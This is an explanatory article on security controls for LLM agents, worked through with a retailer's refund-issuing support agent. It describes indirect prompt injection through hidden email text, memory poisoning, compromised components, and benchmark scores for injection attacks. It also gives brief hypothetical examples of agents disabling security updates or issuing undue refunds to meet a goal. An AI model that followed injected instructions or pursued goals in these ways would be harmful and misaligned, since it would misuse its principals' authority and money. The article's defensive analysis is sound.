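# Primary and Secondary Security Controls for LLM Agents

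## What is an LLM agent, and what is a security control?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. In an LLM agent, the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human direction between steps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent's mistake may move money or delete a file before anyone sees it. Security controls are the measures an organisation takes to make such harm less likely or less severe, and the choice among them depends on how the agent is built and how it can fail.

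### The parts of an agent

Suppose a retailer connects an agent to its customer-support inbox. The agent reads incoming email, looks up customers' accounts and can issue refunds.

| Part | What it does | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the next step from all the text so far | An LLM that the retailer rents from a provider |
| Instructions | State the agent's job and limits in plain language | Answer customers; refund duplicate charges and faulty goods |
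| Tools | Functions that the agent's software runs at the model's request | Read mail, look up an account, issue a refund, send a reply |
| Memory | Carries facts from one task to the next | Notes on earlier complaints |
| Execution environment | The machine and network where the software runs | A server that can reach the mailbox, the customer database and the payment service |
| Credentials | Prove to other systems that the software may act | A mailbox password and a payment-service key |

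Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into similar components and identifies risks for individual components. For instance, malicious text that gets into memory can affect tasks long after the one that introduced it.

Suppose a customer emails the retailer to say that she was charged twice for a $40 order. The agent's software combines her email with the instructions and a description of each tool, and passes the text to the model. The model cannot open the customer database itself, so it outputs a tool call, a short structured request to run the account lookup with her email address. The software runs the lookup, adds the result (two charges of $40 on the same day) to the text, and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The software sends that request to the payment service with the retailer's key attached, and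 the service checks the key and refunds $40 from the retailer's account. The software then runs the model once more to produce a reply to the customer.

The model produces only text. The refund happens when ordinary software executes the call, so the retailer can place a check, independent of the model's judgement, between the request and the refund. The payment service receives a valid key and an amount, but no information about why the model requested the refund.

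### How it goes wrong

Because anyone can write to a support address, a fraudster can send a complaint about a late parcel and hide in it, in white text on a white background, an instruction to refund the customer $900 before answering, written in the style of the retailer's finance team. If the model then produces that refund call, the fraudster has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that places text where the agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside material that the agent processes, as it does here, and direct when the attacker types it into the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides in his CV a command to approve it.

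In SQL injection, text that an attacker enters in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part is command and which part is data. An LLM's input has no such division. The model receives a single sequence of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from it. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

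A further difficulty is that agents are useful partly because they take up new instructions as they work, which Christodorescu and colleagues call dynamic instruction following. A tool's documentation, for example, is supposed to change what an agent does. In the support inbox, an honest customer's email is also a request to move money, so an agent that ignored every emailed request could not do its job. A defence has to identify which requests a customer is allowed to make.

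A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights has manipulated into misusing its authority. Security researchers' name for this kind of misuse comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not keep them apart. The support agent fits the description closely, since it holds the retailer's payment key and acts on text written by strangers.

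The compiler was so easy to misuse because it had ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". An agent's ambient authority consists of the credentials and permissions it inherits from its surroundings without asking for them. For example, the support agent's software attaches the payment key to every refund call, regardless of whose words led to the call. Hardy's remedy was to make a program designate a specific permission each time it acts. The software around a model can still do that, but the model itself remains what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy".

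An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Google gives the example of an agent that emails the wrong "Mike" and so discloses private data. The support agent could confuse two customers with the same surname, type $400 for $40, or invent a refund policy. It could also follow its instructions in a way nobody wanted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign counterparts, describes a hypothetical agent that must maximise a system's uptime and therefore disables security updates to avoid reboots. Similarly, a support agent told to close tickets quickly might give refunds that aren't due, because a refund closes almost any ticket. A filter that looks for malicious text would catch none of these failures, because none of them involves malicious text.

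The remaining route of attack is through the agent's components. The same guidance describes an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component and, because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, can invoke account functions that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. This attack can work even if the model interprets everything correctly, so better instructions or training would do little to prevent it.

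The harm any of these failures can do depends on the blast radius, the most damage that a compromised or mistaken agent can do with the access it has. David C's rule of thumb for prompt injection is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. With the support agent's tools, an attacker could read every customer record the lookup tool can return and issue refunds until somebody notices. A bot with little access can do little damage, though it can still embarrass the company that runs it. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, quotes The Economist on the delivery firm DPD, which switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers found that it would swear on command.

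### Controls and the risk that remains

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives one definition of *control* as a "measure that is modifying risk", including processes, policies, devices and practices. This covers a spending limit, a manager's signature and a log file, whether the measure acts before the harm or reveals it afterwards. The glossary describes *risk* as typically a function of an event's likelihood and its adverse impact, so a control can modify risk by changing either.

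An example with invented figures shows how the two differ. Suppose each hostile email has a 2% chance of producing a fraudulent $900 refund, and a fraudster sends 100 of them. The expected loss is 100 × 0.02 × $900, or $1,800. A filter that halves the chance of success reduces the expected loss to $900. If the payment service instead caps automatic refunds at $50, each email still has a 2% chance of success, but the expected loss falls to $100.

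An attack also becomes more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 emails with a 2% chance each, this is about 87%, and still about 63% with the filter. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about any safeguard that relies on a model's judgement: if it correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%.

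The ceiling also works whether the cause is the fraudster's email, a slip from $40 to $400, or a compromised component, provided that the component cannot change the limit. But it does not limit the number of refunds, so an attacker can collect many small ones unless the retailer also sets a daily total. Another drawback is that a person must handle every genuine refund above $50.

NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. In the example, it is the $100 in expected losses, plus whatever the retailer failed to foresee. David C expects some residual risk from prompt injection in every LLM system, and suggests that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive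 tasks. A refund tool without a ceiling does not seem to meet that standard.

### How tests score a defence

Researchers test security controls by attacking agents as they carry out simulated tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that became a model for later ones. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals, and every user task is paired with every attacker goal in the same setting. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 tests, and the four settings together give 629. In one bank task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while one of the attacker's goals is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker places text in data that the agent retrieves as it works.

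Ordinary code then inspects the simulated inbox or bank account to determine who got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of tests in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the injection, with no harmful side effects.
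- Attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met.

Later users of the benchmark do not always define the middle score so strictly. *SecOPD* (2026), which ran a newer version with 949 pairs, counts any completion of the user's task under attack and notes that the scores are not mutually exclusive. An agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker would still count as completing the task.

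In 2024 the results were poor. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack, and the attacker succeeded in 47.7% of tests. Cohere's Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate of the ten models, about 1%, but it completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. A model that often fails at what its user wants will often fail at what an attacker wants too, and an agent that did nothing would resist every injection but be useless to a retailer.

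Attack success rates alone can also hide how much a defence reduces an agent's ability to complete its tasks. When Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detector that stopped the agent whenever a tool's output looked like an injection, attack success fell to 8%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 50% to 21%. False alarms also disrupted work when there was no attack. Another defence, in which the model chose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted data, had a similar attack success rate of 7.5%, but the agent completed 56% of tasks under attack.

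*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo makes cautious defences look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works, and its data rarely contains instructions the agent ought to follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. AgentDyn's own 60 tasks have both features. On them, a detector from the security company ProtectAI cut attack success against GPT-4o from 37.8% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 53% to zero. The support agent's whole job is to act on requests in other people's email, which is much closer to these tasks than to the ones a detector handles well.

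Even together, the two numbers miss some risks. Attack success rate measures likelihood but not impact, since stealing $5 and stealing $5,000 each count as one success. It also covers only attacks that manipulate the agent through what it reads. Errors the agent makes without an attacker show up as failed ordinary tasks, if at all, and neither number reflects a compromised component.

The result also depends heavily on which goals the testers give the attacker. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that attacks with AgentDojo's original goals now succeed on the first attempt 0% to 2.2% of the time across seven recent models. With goals that are close to the user's own task and lead the agent to an incorrect result, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.8% to 13.7%, and to 32.4% when the attacker had three attempts. For a retailer, the nearest equivalent may be an email that makes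 the agent send a legitimate refund for the wrong amount.

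## How do preventive and detective controls differ, and what makes a control primary?

The $50 ceiling on automatic refunds stops a fraudulent $900 refund before any money moves. Without the ceiling, an employee who read the refund log every Friday might discover the same refund a week after the retailer paid it. The ceiling is a preventive control because it acts before the harmful action takes effect. The log review is a detective control, which reveals a harmful action during or after its execution. A corrective control, such as revoking the agent's payment key, limits or reverses the harm once somebody has noticed it. These classes depend on timing and don't determine which control the retailer should rely on. For some risks, it should rely on the log review.

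### Where the classes come from

Auditors were already distinguishing preventive from detective controls in the early 1970s, as companies moved their accounts onto computers. *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), from the accounting firm Touche Ross, defines preventive controls as those meant to stop errors or unauthorised transactions from occurring. Detective controls are meant to find errors, locate their causes, help correct them, and identify where better prevention would avoid future ones. The firm wanted both kinds because it thought that keeping every error out of a system was not practical or feasible.

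Financial auditors still distinguish preventive from detective controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, defines both in *AS 2201* (2007). Preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud that could misstate a company's accounts, and detective controls aim to find errors or fraud that have already occurred.

A 2002 NIST risk guide divides computer security controls similarly. Preventive controls, such as access control, encryption and authentication, "inhibit attempts to violate security policy". Detective controls warn of violations or attempted violations, and include audit trails, intrusion detection and checksums. A checksum is a number calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

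ISO/IEC 27002:2022, an international catalogue of 93 security controls, classes controls as preventive, detective or corrective. According to Schellman's *What are the Attributes in ISO 27002?* (2022), an explainer from a certification firm, a preventive control acts before a threat occurs, a detective control when it occurs, and a corrective control after it. A control can have more than one of these tags, according to the website ISO27001security. Schellman suggests using the tags to check whether a set of controls is balanced, for instance whether an organisation that has invested in prevention can also detect an incident.

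The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets internal-control standards for federal agencies, treats correction as part of detection. Under its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a detective control must discover an unintended result and correct it promptly, and its effectiveness depends on how quickly the correction comes. Treating corrective controls as a separate class makes it easier to notice when either detection or correction is missing. For example, the retailer could have an excellent fraud alert but nobody on duty at night with authority to revoke the payment key.

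### The timing test

For an agent, the test is whether the measure acts before the harmful action takes effect. To apply it, the retailer has to identify the action and when it does damage. The fraudulent refund does damage when the payment service sends the money. The retailer has lost nothing before then, even though the hostile email has arrived and the model has produced the refund call.

| Measure | How it works in the support agent | When it acts | Class |
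|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | The software runs only the tools on a fixed list, so a call to any other tool fails | Before the call runs | Preventive |
| Scoped credential | The payment key works only for refunds of up to $50 to the card that paid | Before the money moves | Preventive |
| Classifier that blocks | A program labels each refund call acceptable or suspicious, and the software drops the suspicious ones | Before the call runs | Preventive |
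| The same classifier, alert only | The software runs every call and messages the security team about suspicious ones | While the refund goes through, or just after | Detective |
| Human approval | The software holds the refund until an employee agrees to it | Before the call runs | Preventive |
| Weekly log review | An employee reads the week's refunds on Friday | Up to seven days afterwards | Detective |
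| Rollback | The retailer cancels the refund or restores an altered record | After somebody detects the problem | Corrective |

The same classifier, with the same error rate, can either block or alert, depending on whether the agent's software waits for its result before acting. A retailer might reasonably run a new classifier in alert-only mode for a month to count its false alarms, but the classifier won't prevent any harmful actions during that month.

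Human approval can likewise change from a preventive control to a detective one. If refunds go out immediately and an employee confirms them each evening, the approval is a detective control despite its name. Published labels don't always follow timing either. *Agentic AI* (2025), from the security non-profit OWASP, lists user approval of financial actions among its "reactive" measures, although an approval that holds the call takes effect before the action.

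A detective control can also become preventive if the action it monitors is delayed. Suppose the payment service collects refunds during the day and sends them at midnight. An alert at noon leaves twelve hours to cancel a bad refund before any money moves. Where customers can tolerate the wait, a delay like this may be an easy way to get more protection from a monitor the retailer already has.

A control's class also depends on which harm is at issue. To leak customer records, a manipulated agent must look them up and then send them somewhere. A monitor that detects an unusual lookup and suspends the agent before it sends anything is detective for the lookup and preventive for the leak. Similarly, revoking the payment key after a fraudulent refund is corrective for that refund and preventive for the attacker's next attempt.

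This is why the timing test refers to the harmful action, not the threat. Under Schellman's wording for the ISO tags, a classifier that blocks a refund call is hard to classify because the threat (the hostile email) has already occurred when the classifier runs. Under the timing test, the classifier is clearly preventive because no money has moved.

A control can be classified as preventive even if it prevents only some of the harm. For example, the scoped key stops every refund above $50 but does not stop a fraudulent refund of $40.

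### What makes a control primary

A primary control is the one an organisation relies on to keep a given risk acceptable. A secondary control limits or reveals the harm if the primary control fails. Neither definition specifies when the control acts.

One way to find the primary control is to work out the residual risk with each control alone and compare it with the risk the organisation will accept. GAO asks agencies to make this kind of comparison, with managers defining a risk tolerance and revising their response if the residual risk exceeds it.

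With the retailer's 100 hostile emails, the filter alone left an expected loss of $900 and the ceiling alone left $100. If the retailer will accept an expected loss of $200, only the ceiling is sufficient by itself, so it is the primary control and the filter is secondary, although both are preventive. Together they reduce the expected loss to $50, assuming that the filter works equally well on small refunds. A retailer that would accept only $75 needs both, so they are jointly primary. McGraw Hill's *Key Terms*, an auditing textbook's glossary, uses the term "complementary controls" for controls that function together to achieve the same objective.

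Auditors reason similarly when deciding which of a company's controls to test. The PCAOB tells them to choose controls based on whether they sufficiently address the risk, "individually or in combination", rather than on labels such as preventive or detective. Auditors commonly call the controls they select key controls, probably the closest established term to *primary control*. However, a key control matters to an auditor's conclusion about financial reporting, whereas a primary control can apply to any risk the organisation has identified.

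*Types Of Security Controls* (2022), from the security company PurpleSec, describes compensating controls as alternatives for cases where "a primary control is not feasible". A compensating control therefore replaces a missing control, while a secondary control backs up one that is in place. If the payment service cannot attach a ceiling to a key, the retailer might instead have an employee approve every refund above $50. The approval step is a compensating control, and it is also the primary control because the retailer now relies on it.

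PCAOB requires that a compensating control, to count as mitigation, be precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material, meaning large enough to matter to the accounts. By that standard, a monthly comparison of total refunds with total sales might compensate for a missing control against a $50,000 fraud, but it would be too coarse to reveal a single $900 refund.

*Defence in depth* is an arrangement of controls in which several layers protect the same thing, so that one failure doesn't expose it. The term does not identify which layer the organisation relies on. A retailer with five weak filters has some depth but may still have no primary control against a determined fraudster, particularly if the same trick defeats all five.

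Neither of two public schemes for agent security formally classes controls as *primary* or *secondary*. OWASP sorts its measures into proactive, reactive and detective. *Controls for agentic systems*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, ranks controls in three levels of criticality. These levels are closer to a measure of reliance, but they rank how necessary each control is, and several controls for one risk can share the top level. An organisation using either scheme still has to decide which control it is relying on.

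### When the primary control is a detective one

For most serious risks, the primary control is preventive, because detecting a large loss afterwards does little to make it acceptable. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient and generally effective against fraud and improper payments. The 2025 revision of GAO's standards emphasizes this priority more than earlier editions did. But preventive and primary controls can fail to coincide in several ways.

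A detective control is most clearly primary when the risk is that nobody can trace an agent's actions. Suppose the retailer finds the $900 refund but cannot tell which email led to it, or whether the agent or an employee issued it. An allowlist or a spending ceiling would not provide this information. OWASP recommends logging for this risk, including audit trails that nobody can alter afterwards, and NIST lists audit trails as an example of a detective control. The log is the primary control for this risk, although it is secondary for the risk of fraudulent refunds.

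The log seems to be preventive here if the software refuses to run any call that it cannot first record, because the harm in question is an unrecorded action. Here again, a mechanism's class depends on its position and on the harm being considered. The retailer relies on the log whether it is preventive or detective.

Cost can also be a reason to make a detective control primary. According to Touche Ross, no control should cost more than the consequences of what it is meant to prevent or detect. If the agent gives out 1,000 goodwill credits a month, each worth $5, and 2% of them are mistakes, the monthly loss is $100. Approving every credit, at one minute each, would take an employee almost 17 hours a month. Checking a sample at the end of the month is the better primary control, as long as the retailer also looks for signs of a sudden increase.

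Sometimes prevention would be preferable but isn't feasible. A customer who falsely reports that a parcel arrived broken sends much the same email as an honest one, and no rule about tools or amounts separates the two. The retailer may have to rely on noticing, over several months, that an unusual number of these reports come from one address. GAO considers such situations rare and advises managers facing them to strengthen and speed up their detective controls.

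### Why timing matters more for agents than for most staff

Human employees also make mistakes and fall for fraud. Companies have long supervised routine work largely by checking it afterwards, with reconciliations, spot checks and audits. This works well enough when mistakes accumulate slowly and are reversible, but both conditions are less likely to hold with agents.

On speed, a rough formula is enough. If harmful actions occur at a steady rate, the loss before a detective control stops them is

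loss = actions per hour × loss per action × (hours to detect + hours to respond).

Suppose a fraudster finds a type of email that reliably gets a $40 refund, just under the ceiling. A clerk who approved twelve of these requests an hour through a 40-hour week would pay out $19,200 before a weekly review. An agent that approved one a minute around the clock would pay out $403,200 before the same review, about twenty times as much.

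Faster detection greatly reduces the loss. If an alert sounds at the first refund and somebody revokes the key half an hour later, the loss is about $1,200. But this requires the alert to work and a person to respond at any hour. A limit of $1,000 a day on total refunds keeps the week's loss to $7,000 even if nobody looks at the log, because it applies however fast the agent works.

Speed is a problem for some preventive controls too. A human approver acts before the refund, but an agent can produce requests faster than a person can read them. OWASP warns that people cannot keep up with systems with many agents and may rush their approvals. This favours automated controls, which GAO considers generally more reliable because they are less susceptible to human error. That reasoning applies better to a fixed spending limit than to a classifier that makes errors of its own.

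Automation also removes the pauses between steps. Touche Ross observed in 1973 that a single entry could set off a chain of transactions inside a computer, and that authorisation built into the program was replacing the manual approvals between them. The firm recommended applying controls as early in the process as feasible, to limit both the damage to files and the work of correcting them. Somebody could examine an ordinary program's chain of transactions in advance, but an agent's model selects each step as it goes. Approval of the original task therefore cannot cover everything the agent may do, and the retailer needs a check at each tool call with serious consequences.

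Detection can also deter human staff, but it may not deter agents. GAO notes that controls that make detection and prosecution more likely can deter fraud. A clerk who knows that an auditor reads the refund log has a reason not to steal. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, so it would be unwise to assume that the prospect of Friday's review will make a manipulated model more careful. The review may still deter the fraudster who writes the emails, but only if the retailer has some chance of identifying him.

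However quickly a detective control works, it can reduce the loss from a harmful action only to the extent that the harm can be reversed. Let *L* be the loss from one harmful action, *q* the chance that somebody detects it in time to respond, and *r* the share of the loss that a response can recover. The expected remaining loss is *L*(1 − *qr*). For the $900 refund, suppose the retailer has a 90% chance of noticing in time and can then recover 80% of the money. The expected remaining loss is $252. If the agent has instead emailed a customer's records to a stranger, *r* is close to zero, because the retailer cannot make the stranger forget them. Even perfect detection then leaves nearly all of the loss, although it may stop the agent from sending a second customer's records.

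The danger comes from making irreversible mistakes at speed. A clerk can also email the wrong person, but an agent could send thousands of such emails before anyone opened the first alert. Rollback also carries some risk. Touche Ross warned that corrections are more complex than original entries and more likely to contain errors, and wanted controls on them to be at least as strict. When an agent reverses its own mistake, the reversal therefore needs the same checks as the original action.

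Many of an agent's actions are easy to undo, however. If the support agent puts a ticket in the wrong category or writes a poor draft reply that an employee will edit, somebody can correct the mistake in seconds after a later check. Holding every such action for approval would slow the agent down for almost no gain in safety. The retailer can let the agent do this work freely and reserve its preventive controls for refunds, outgoing messages and access to customer records.

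## How do risk taxonomies assign controls to risks?

The retailer can start its list of controls from taxonomies published by government agencies, companies and non-profits. These are organised lists of what can go wrong with an agent, and most recommend controls for each item. They are more useful for finding risks the retailer has overlooked, such as a false refund policy planted in the agent's memory, than for deciding which control to rely on. Some rank controls by how compulsory they are, others do not rank them, and several classify the same control in ways that are hard to reconcile.

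### From an agent's capabilities to a list of controls

The most explicit method is GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, build each risk from three parts:

- The element is the part of the system where the risk begins. It can be a component (the model, tools, instructions or memory), a feature of the design (such as access roles or monitoring), or a capability, meaning something the agent can do on its own, such as run code or make payments.
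- The failure mode is the way things go wrong. The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction.
- The hazard is the resulting harm, from nine categories that include data breaches, fraud and the spread of false information.

Khoo and colleagues analyse capabilities because lists of tools become obsolete quickly and don't correspond neatly to risks. Several search services give an agent the same capability, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub gives it many.

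An organisation first lists what its agent does and finds the matching capabilities. In GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*, an agent that sends emails to other people on its own has the capability "official communication", and a system has a capability if any of its agents does. Some risks come with a capability, while others are baseline risks, which GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* applies to every agent.

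The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those that fall below its chosen thresholds. Only the remaining risks need controls from the register. Level 0 controls are requirements that, in GovTech's words, "cannot be waived". Level 1 controls are ones the organisation should adopt or sensibly adapt, and Level 2 controls are good practice, especially for high-risk systems.

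Level 0 controls "cannot be waived", but they are required only when the risk they address meets the organisation's thresholds. One example in Khoo and colleagues uses thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A catastrophic failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would fall below the likelihood threshold, so the organisation would not have to adopt even the Level 0 controls for it.

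In February 2026, GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* contained 46 risks and 88 controls. LatticeFlow, a compliance company, hosts a copy titled *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* that lists 108 controls, apparently because it counts a control again under each risk where it appears. The worked examples in Khoo and colleagues seem to use an earlier register. They list 48 applicable risks for a coding agent, two more than the February 2026 register contains, and include risks numbered 53 and 54 for a research agent. An organisation that adopts ARC should therefore record which version it used.

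### Two entries from the register

The standard example is prompt injection through malicious websites. The element is the capability to search the internet, the failure mode is manipulation by an outsider, and the hazard could be any of the nine. Khoo and colleagues score this risk for a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes research reports, giving it 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could do harm outside the system, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done this in real cases and need no access to the system. Both scores meet the thresholds, so the controls apply.

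The register lists three controls for this risk. At Level 0, the agent should search through a structured service instead of copying whole web pages, and a detector should screen inputs for injections. At Level 1, the agent should favour results from trustworthy sites. All three make a successful injection less likely, but none of them limits what the agent can do once an injection has succeeded. GovTech warns that detectors trained on past attacks may miss new ones. A retailer that adopted all three controls would have met the register's requirements for this risk but could still lose $900 to a fraudster who worded an injection in a new way.

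The second entry covers a model that is not capable or reliable enough for its job, which would include the support agent's typing $400 for $40. It has four controls:

| Control | Level |
|---|---|
| Compare several models in structured tests before choosing one | 0 |
| Log everything that goes into and comes out of the model, and review it regularly | 0 |
| Require human approval before high-impact actions | 1 |
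| Read the system card, the developer's own report on the model's tests and limits | 2 |

Here logging ranks above human approval, although only approval could stop the $400 refund. The ranking makes sense if a level measures how widely a control should apply. Nearly every organisation can keep a log at little cost, whereas approval can slow an agent so much that the agent isn't worth having. On that reading, a Level 0 control is a minimum standard and not necessarily the retailer's primary control.

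The level assigned to human approval also depends on which risk entry the retailer consults. It is at Level 1 for an unreliable model, but the entry on tool misuse has an almost identical control, human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions", at Level 0. The entry on unauthorised business transactions, probably the closest match for a fraudulent refund, has nothing at Level 0. At Level 1 it lists a separate program that executes the transactions an agent proposes, and at Level 2 it lists confirmation through a second channel. All three entries are relevant because the support agent chooses among tools and moves money, so the retailer would have to apply the strictest.

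### Errors in the register

Some of ARC's pairings look like mistakes. For example, the entry on revealing personal information lists ways to reduce hallucinations, while the control that removes personal information from outputs appears one entry earlier, under controversial content. The control for controversial content is also one entry too early. A block of controls seems to have shifted up by one row. LatticeFlow's copy has the same pairings, which suggests that the error is in GovTech's data and not just in the paper's layout.

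The slip affects some of the controls that matter most for security. Least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, appears under "feedback loops and runaway agent behaviour" but is missing from the next entry, on excessive permissions. The entry on leaked transaction credentials lists fraud detection and a filter for web content, but no controls for storing keys safely or making them expire. Khoo and colleagues list this filter under prompt injection from websites in the body of their paper, which is further evidence that it has moved to the wrong entry.

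The retailer's main threat, a hostile email, falls in the affected part of the register. The closest entry is prompt injection through malicious files or data, where the recommended controls are favouring search results from trustworthy sites and logging the system's health. Neither would help against instructions hidden in white text in an email. The obvious control, scanning outside files before the agent reads them, is listed under the previous entry in the register.

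A careful reader can correct most of these errors by hand, but a team that fills in a checklist automatically may miss them. The register also has readers outside GovTech. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, Singapore's national framework for agents refers organisations to ARC for sample controls.

### Playbooks for groups of threats

OWASP begins with the attacker. Version 1.1 of its guide, from December 2025, describes 17 threats and has six questions for finding out which of them apply:

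1. Does the agent work out for itself the steps needed to reach its goal?
2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools or other systems?
4. Does the system depend on authentication, meaning checks that users and programs are who they claim to be?
5. Does it need people in order to work?
6. Does it consist of several agents that interact?

Each question leads to a group of threats and, in effect, to a playbook of countermeasures. For the support agent, the answer is yes to the first four questions, and to the fifth if employees approve its larger refunds. As many as five of the six playbooks therefore apply to a fairly simple agent, so the retailer gets a thorough list of measures but little help choosing among them.

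OWASP's memory playbook shows how the method works. In one OWASP scenario that closely fits the retailer, an attacker plants a false refund policy in memory that several customer-service agents share, and the agents pay out under it. The playbook's proactive steps include scanning each new entry before the agent saves it, recording its source, and keeping what the agent learns in one customer's session out of the next. The reactive steps include looking for unexpected changes and restoring an earlier version of the memory. The detective steps trace how stored knowledge developed over time.

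These steps depend on one another. The retailer can restore an earlier version only if it saved one before the attack, and can pick the right version only if it knows when the false policy arrived. OWASP's arrangement makes this easier to see than a flat list would, but it doesn't show which step the retailer should rely on most. Scanning is unlikely to be that step, since a false refund policy may read exactly like a true one. Allowing only the retailer's own staff to write refund policies into memory would be simpler and would work however plausible the attacker's text was.

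OWASP also published a shorter list in December 2025, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its first three risks are agent goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. The numbering ranks risks, so a control listed under the first risk isn't necessarily more valuable than one listed under the tenth.

### Organising controls by stage or by who can apply them

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, use one scheme for risks and a different one for controls. Their May 2026 guidance has five categories of risk:

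- Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access or an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks cover an agent that pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or follows an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components.
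- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action.

The recommended practices, however, are organized by the four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. Developers and operators can each read the chapter that applies to their work. But the guidance doesn't link specific risks to specific practices, so readers have to work out which practices address which risks.

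In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity. The relevant advice is spread over all four stages, so collecting it can take a lot of work. The design stage covers separate identities for agents, the development stage covers checks on third-party tools, the deployment stage covers isolation, and the operation stage covers a fresh authorisation check for each request.

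Some advice also appears in unexpected sections. The section on managing third-party components includes a rule that high-stakes actions need approval from a human and several agents, although the rule has little to do with where a component came from. A retailer deciding who should approve refunds could easily miss it, but would find similar advice in the section on human oversight.

Where the agencies express a priority, they give it to several things at once. They call strict adherence to least privilege "critical" and describe governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites". That is reasonable, given that they advise organisations to confine agents to low-risk tasks, but the retailer still can't tell from it which control to fund first.

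Google organises its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) by control. Google's *Controls* has 24 entries, each listing the risks the control addresses and who can apply it. These parties are model creators, who build models, and model consumers, who build products with them. The retailer is a consumer, so it can set the agent's permissions, require user approval and keep logs, all of which Google assigns to consumers alone. Google assigns the cleaning of training data to creators. No other scheme here divides the work so clearly, and the division helps a buyer see which protections it cannot expect its supplier to provide.

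SAIF does not rank the controls it assigns to a risk. Google links agent permissions to "rogue actions", disclosure of sensitive data and insecure connected systems, but not to prompt injection. This is defensible, because a permission such as a refund limit reduces an injection's impact, not its likelihood, and Google treats the harmful action as a separate risk. Yet Google links output filtering to prompt injection, even though the filter also acts only after the model has taken in the attacker's text. A retailer that searched the SAIF page only for "prompt injection" would find filters, adversarial training and some general measures, but would miss the refund limit.

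### NIST's overlays and an older mapping

NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, for AI systems. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them to a particular kind of system. The concept paper described the uses the overlays would cover but did not assign finished controls to each agent risk, so the retailer cannot yet use it to answer the question about refunds. The approach could suit large organisations that already audit their systems against the catalogue, because they could adapt an existing process to agents instead of creating a new one.

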